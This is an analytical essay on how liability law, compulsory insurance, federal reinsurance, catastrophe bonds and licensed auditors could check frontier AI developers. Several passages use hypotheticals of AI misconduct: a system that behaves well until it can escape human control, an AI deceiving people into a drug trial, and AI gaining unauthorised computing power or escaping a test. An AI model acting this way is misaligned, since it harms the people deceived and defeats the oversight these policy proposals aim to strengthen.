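Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, explain why insurance cannot make up for weak liability. If developers do not expect to pay for the harm they cause, they have no reason to insure against it. If a law forced them to buy insurance, the premiums would not reflect the real danger. Suppose a developer's models cause $100 million of harm in an average year, and victims can prove their case for only a tenth of it. A $20 million safeguard that halves the harm would save society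 $50 million but save the insurer only $5 million in claims, so no insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for the safeguard.

Negligence law could give an insurer a reason to hold safety back. Courts often judge a company by normal practice in its industry. Trout warns that an insurer covering all the developers might not want one of them to introduce a much better safeguard, because the others would then look careless. The insurer would still want every developer to meet the existing standard. Strict liability removes this problem, because the insurer pays regardless of what other developers do.

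Trout's historical example is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work without requiring workers to prove fault. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers probably contributed, but factories changed in many other ways over those two decades.

Strict liability also has a cost that its supporters tend to overlook. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover, and Geistfeld argues that making companies insure the same losses would duplicate that cover, which customers would pay for through higher prices. Strict liability might therefore leave people worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer. This objection is weaker for catastrophes, because few people have enough insurance of their own to cover one.

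AI liability law is still unsettled. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that the protection American software companies have long had from lawsuits is starting to weaken. Tech Policy Press reports that the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI, and that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. This uncertainty makes insurers charge more. It also discourages them from investing in prevention, because they cannot tell which accidents they will have to pay for.

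### Disasters that nobody could pay for

Even under perfect liability law, the richest developer is judgment-proof if an accident does enough damage, meaning that it cannot pay the full amount. If a developer has $100 billion in assets and $20 billion of insurance, an accident that does $12 trillion of damage costs it and its insurer no more than one that does $120 billion.

Losses on that scale are conceivable. Experts worry that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, by one estimate that Trout cites. American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital to pay all their unexpected losses. A government could cover more, but taxpayers would then bear the cost.

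Insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction, because there would be no victim left to sue, no court to hear the case and no insurer to pay. An insurer could therefore promise to cover extinction without ever losing money. Developers could also escape liability for less extreme disasters if the courts were left unable to function.

Trout hopes that insurance would still help indirectly. If the same weaknesses could cause both a $5 billion accident and a far worse one, an insurer trying to prevent the first would also make the second less likely. This argument is reasonable for weaknesses such as poor security around a powerful model. It is less reassuring in a case Weil describes, where an AI system behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, because such a system might not cause any smaller accidents for an insurer to notice.

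Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. The developer would compensate them and also pay punitive damages, an extra sum based on the much larger disaster the system might have caused. Developers would then have a reason to prevent disasters that no court could punish afterwards.

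The method depends on how many near misses there are. If the most a developer could pay at one time is $20 billion, and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the payments could reflect a catastrophe costing $20 trillion. With ten near misses, they could reflect only $200 billion. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

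### Could other companies' insurers press AI developers?

Car insurers fought for airbags even though they didn't insure carmakers. They paid for injuries that carmakers could reduce. Insurers that have no contract with a frontier developer could be in a similar position. According to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, insurers are already exposed to AI losses through policies for technology companies, doctors who use AI, and victims of cyberattacks.

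Life insurers might have the strongest interest in preventing the worst misuse of AI. They generally pay when a policyholder dies in a pandemic, whether it began naturally or in a terrorist's laboratory. Trout reports that they already use epidemic models to plan for pandemics, and that European rules require them to hold capital in case one occurs. There is little sign so far that they have tried to influence AI developers.

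These insurers could copy some of what car insurers did. A group of them could pay to test every major model, which would cost far less than crashing cars, and publish the results. A malpractice insurer could then offer a discount to doctors who used models that scored well. Developers that want to sell to hospitals would have a reason to improve their scores, though only on the problems the tests measured. Outside testers would have trouble examining models that developers use internally or offer to only a few customers.

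Insurers could also sue developers. When an insurer pays a customer's claim, it can usually take over the customer's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, subject to the same limits. If a business's contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, the business's insurer can recover no more than that. An injured stranger has no such contract, but he or his insurer would still have to prove negligence.

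At least one insurer has reportedly sued an AI developer over costs the insurer itself had incurred. Red Dog Security's blog post *Who Pays When It Breaks* says Nippon Life Insurance sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026. A former beneficiary had used ChatGPT to write 44 legal motions citing invented cases, and Nippon Life had spent about $300,000 responding to them. If insurers won enough cases like this, developers would have to take insurers' losses seriously, even without a campaign for new rules.

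The car insurers had three advantages that AI insurers lack. First, they could not stop paying for crashes without giving up their main business, and in 1974 they could not count on being able to raise their prices. AI is a small part of what most insurers cover, and regulators have let many of them exclude it. An insurer that can exclude a loss from its policies has little reason to spend years lobbying to prevent it.

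Car insurers also had a specific device to campaign for, the airbag. Engineers could show that it inflated in time, Allstate could drive cars that had one, and economists could compare its price with the injuries it prevented. Insurers could make a similar case for some simple AI safeguards, such as software that limits how much money an agent can spend, but they have nothing comparable to recommend against a model that evades its developer's control.

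Finally, car insurers had a federal safety law to enforce, as State Farm did in the Supreme Court. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is a California law of 2025, S.B. 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and the safeguards they use. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps the financial penalty at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The reports may help insurers judge a developer, but the law has no requirement like the airbag rule that insurers could defend in court.

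## Which laws would make insurers a check on AI developers?

Frontier developers have little reason to buy catastrophe cover and insurers are reluctant to sell it, so plans to give insurers influence over developers rely on a legal requirement, public money or a new kind of investor. No American legislature appears to have passed any of the plans below. Lawmakers have shown more interest in private auditors, whom the developers would usually choose and pay.

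| Proposal | Who takes part | Which harms | How much | Who provides it | Who pays beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | A few frontier developers | Named catastrophes | $2 billion or more each | One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual | The developer, while it has money |
| Broad mandate | Many developers and businesses that use AI | Mostly small accidents | About $100 million each | Any insurer, including a captive | The developer or business, while it has money |
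| Three tiers | Frontier developers | Routine losses and catastrophes | Split between the tiers | Private insurers and an industry pool | The federal government |
| Government indemnity | Developers of the largest models | Disasters too big to insure | Whatever the government can pay | The federal government | Nobody |
| Catastrophe bonds | Developers that choose to, unless a law requires it | Events named in the bond | $350 million to $500 million for the whole industry at first | Investors | The developer, while it has money |

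### A narrow mandate or a broad one?

Trout describes both kinds of mandate and thinks the broad one would achieve little. Insurers would compete for the new customers, and some would charge too little to win them and collect claims data. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Even if the law didn't, catastrophes would be a minor part of a policy with a $100 million limit, and no insurer would build an institution to prevent them. One insider told Trout that the job might go to a working group or to someone who was already busy. Google and Microsoft would use their captive insurers.

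Trout's preferred law would cover only the few companies at the frontier of AI. Their insurer could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, biological or nuclear harm, or widespread failures of AI agents. Captive insurers would not qualify, and the insurer would need a high financial-strength rating, such as an A from AM Best. Trout would also consider requiring the insurer to search regularly for dangers nobody has thought of yet, because insurers have priced those worst.

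Insurers quoted Trout annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the amount covered, for smaller amounts. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. The largest companies could afford that but a smaller rival might not, so Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a company's activity.

### Who would sell $2 billion of cover?

If the law required developers to carry insurance and no insurer would sell it, the mandate would amount to a ban, which Trout does not want. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, insurers together cover a risk that the ordinary market will not, under compulsion if necessary. A mutual should be cheaper for developers because it would return any surplus to its members. It could also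 borrow engineers from the developers, who have most of the relevant expertise.

That is his main answer to the complaint that nobody has the data to price this risk. CSIS would address the lack of data more directly, with a national database of AI incidents modelled on the one American aviation staff use to report safety problems. It calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the other three depend on it. A database would help with common errors fairly quickly, but for catastrophes it could record only near misses.

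A mutual with so few members would also be fragile. Suppose five developers each buy $2 billion of cover for $160 million a year, or 8%. The mutual would collect $800 million a year, so a single full claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. In its early years it would have to buy reinsurance or bill its members after an accident, which would come to $400 million each for a full claim. Nuclear operators have agreed to pay for each other's accidents in this way. But an AI disaster would probably frighten customers and investors away from every AI company, so members would be billed when they were least able to pay.

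A mutual with few members also has an advantage, because each member has a lot to lose from the others' mistakes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how a law could create this incentive without requiring anyone to buy insurance, by making frontier companies partly responsible for each other's catastrophic failures. The companies might then agree to share safety technology or voluntarily form a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing with one another.

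Competitors that share information risk breaking antitrust law, though. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says they would need an intermediary. A mutual might serve as one, but it would still need close watching if all the leading developers used it to agree on when to release models.

### Public money behind private cover

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three tiers of insurance. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The paper draws on American programmes for nuclear accidents, terrorism, crops, floods and medical malpractice, and presents insurance as an alternative to licensing and detailed rules.

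The federal tier is easier to justify than the pool, because insurers already cover some recurring losses, but it could become a subsidy. Suppose private insurers pay the first $500 million of a loss, the government pays the rest, and a $50 billion accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The federal promise is then worth about $50 million a year. If the developer gets it free, taxpayers bear that cost and the developer has less reason to prevent the accident. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop, similar to the nuclear one, but to phase it in.

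The government could charge for its promise, as it once did with nuclear operators. But it based their fee on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more carefully did not lower the fee. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a fee based on risk. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join a federal programme and pay for each training run.

Suppose experts put the chance that a new model causes a $5 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000. A government fee could equal the expected damage, which is $500 million. A private insurer with a $2 billion limit would charge only $200,000, before expenses and profit, because it would never have to pay more than $2 billion. A government fee is attractive because it can reflect damage too large for any insurer or developer to pay for.

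The 1 in 10,000 figure is hard to estimate. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and they earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect 20% of the group to call a model dangerous and 35% do, those who called it dangerous get the bonus. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

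Developers would still want to report low risks to keep their fees down. Trout would therefore leave a company's own answers out when setting its fee, make sure independent experts outnumber developers, and fine anyone who colludes. These rules discourage dishonest answers, but the experts could still be wrong, for example if they all share the same blind spot.

His sample survey question also covers models trained with a given amount of computing power, without mentioning individual companies' safeguards. A fee set that way would discourage very large training runs, but a careful developer might pay as much as a careless one.

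Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, favouring projects that several developers support so that the money goes to work the whole industry finds useful. Under the matching formula he recommends, the government would add $12 million to a project that received $1 million from each of four developers, but nothing to one that received $4 million from a single developer. Spending the fees this way also means they would not build up into a fund for victims, so taxpayers would pay for a disaster. For extinction risks, the programme would in effect be a tax on risky training runs.

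Weil's punitive damages have the same aim, since courts would make developers pay for near misses that suggest a risk of a much larger disaster. Trout raises four objections. The idea is new and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Useful near misses may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the link between a small accident and a catastrophe inconsistently. And developers might decide that spending on lawyers is a safer investment than spending on safeguards. These are serious problems, but unlike a fee based on computing power, Weil's method singles out the company whose model misbehaved.

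### A catastrophe bond from issue to payout

A catastrophe bond pays for a rare disaster with investors' money. Insurers have long used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers issue them too.

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover in case its models carry out a destructive cyberattack. It sets up a separate company, a special purpose vehicle, which sells $100 million of bonds to hedge funds and other professional investors. The vehicle puts the proceeds in safe assets that are easy to sell and holds them as collateral. Because the money is set aside before any attack, compensation for victims does not depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent.

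Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which serves as an insurance premium. Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year, which is a guess because there are no past AI catastrophes to base it on. Investors would want that 2% back plus another four to six times as much, which makes a coupon of 10% to 14%. Buyers of ordinary catastrophe bonds have accepted roughly two to five times the expected loss.

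At 12% a year, a three-year, $100 million bond would cost the developer $36 million. If nothing triggers the bond, the investors keep that money and get their $100 million back.

The contract also has to define the trigger, the event that lets the vehicle pay out. The trigger might be an AI system gaining access to more than a stated amount of computing power without permission. If that happened, the vehicle would move the $100 million into escrow, a locked account, until a court decided whether the developer was liable. If the court awarded victims $60 million, that money would come from the account and the investors would get the other $40 million.

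A bond could instead pay only after a court rules, which is accurate but slow. Or it could pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a certain total. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but a careful company's bond could pay out because of losses a careless company caused.

Reti and Weil want the coupon to depend on an independent index of each developer's safety. If better security cut the expected loss from 2% to 1%, and investors still wanted five times the expected loss on top of it, the coupon would fall from 12% to 6%. The developer would save $6 million a year on its $100 million bond. That might pay for some extra security staff, but it would hardly slow a company racing its competitors. The bonds might do more good by forcing developers to publish information about their safeguards and let in outside auditors, because investors would be reluctant to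 buy otherwise.

The initial market would be small. Reti and Weil suppose that five developers might each spend $10 million a year on coupons, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover for all five together. Trout's mandate would require at least four times as much cover from a single developer. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, given legal requirements and more confident investors.

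Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, whereas an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares too. Some investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. AI Frontiers also suggests that if AI catastrophe bonds failed to sell at a plausible price, that would be a sign the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. It might also mean that investors did not understand what would trigger a payout.

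Bondholders are even further removed from AI developers than insurers are. They would rely on whoever compiled the safety index, so the bonds would need trustworthy auditors.

### Private auditors chosen by developers

Ball's plan is the most detailed case for auditors. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members once a year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It could still be sued for recklessness, or if its own model escaped from a test and hurt somebody.

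Developers might all choose the most lenient certifying body. Ball proposes letting the government revoke a negligent body's licence, which would strip the legal protection from every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a body that was careless in certifying their competitors. But the penalty is so heavy that the government might hesitate to use it on a body that had certified most of the industry.

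Ball wants the legal protection partly because he distrusts the courts. He notes that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in American injury lawsuits, and that expanded liability contributed to an insurance crisis in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, day-care centres and even towns struggled to get insurance. Stricter liability therefore may not draw insurers into AI. Weil and Arnold reply that liability grows automatically with the danger and leaves developers free to find the cheapest precautions. They would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, but not at the expense of injured strangers, who had no chance to negotiate.

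Ball's plan would also weaken insurers' interest in safety. If a developer owes nothing when a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, its liability insurer owes nothing either. One of Ball's milder versions would limit full protection to harm below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. If victims of larger disasters could sue, insurers would still have a reason to prevent those disasters.

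LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes what American lawmakers have done with the idea. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, but it failed in the 2025–26 session. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his plan, backed the bill. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a company defend itself in court but won't protect it completely.

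The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, would require outside checks. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a critical commentary, describes the bill's tiers of requirements. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor would check every year that they followed it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough. A young company below those thresholds could therefore build a very dangerous model without needing a verifier.

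The tiers spare small companies the heaviest costs, but the commentary warns that too few verifiers might qualify and that new competitors might wait months for an appointment. The bill would have a federal watchdog check for such shortages every year. Fathom supports the bill because it would let verifiers compete to improve their methods and let the government revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved poor.

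By mid-September 2026, Congress had taken no action on the bill beyond referring it to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December.

Meanwhile, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI voluntarily promised to hire auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

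In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). An insurer could still use these audits by asking to see the results before it sells a policy.

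### Are insurers more honest judges than auditors?

LawAI argues that an auditor whom the developer picks and pays has a conflict of interest, and that compulsory insurance would make the insurer risk its own capital on its judgement. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and notices a weakness that adds a 1% yearly chance of disaster. If the auditor insists on a repair, the developer may hire another auditor, and the first would lose its $5 million a year. If the auditor keeps quiet and the disaster happens, it may lose its licence and a business worth $100 million, but a 1% chance of that costs it only $1 million a year on average. For an insurer with $2 billion at stake, the same weakness adds $20 million a year in expected claims.

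An insurer that made a large enough profit on the policy might still ignore the weakness to keep the customer. Trout's mandate would reduce that temptation by leaving developers with only one insurer. But if that insurer is a mutual, the developers own it, and they might press it to charge too little or be lenient with them. Trout relies on the financial rating to prevent this. Members would also pay for each other's accidents, so the careful ones would have a reason to object. Neither safeguard would help much if all the developers were overconfident in the same way.

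Insurers might also try to exclude the danger from their policies. A mandate can forbid particular exclusions, but disputes would remain over harms the law did not name. Insurers could also lobby for weaker liability, since they would then pay fewer claims. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more when the defendant has insurance, and that a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. This is reassuring about injury law in general, but a single insurer owned by the whole AI industry would have unusually wealthy allies, and nobody has studied a closely comparable case.

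Insurers and auditors might also displace direct regulation. Trout accepts that if private bodies seem to be managing the danger, the government may never hire the experts it needs to do so itself. He thinks private oversight and regulation can also support each other, as when insurers tried out airbags and then campaigned for a law.

The FRONTIER Act would deliberately override state laws that impose new duties on developers over risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to BillTrack50. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside audits are not enough and wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act would leave routine reviews to private verifiers but let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An insurer would have similar power only if the law made cover compulsory.
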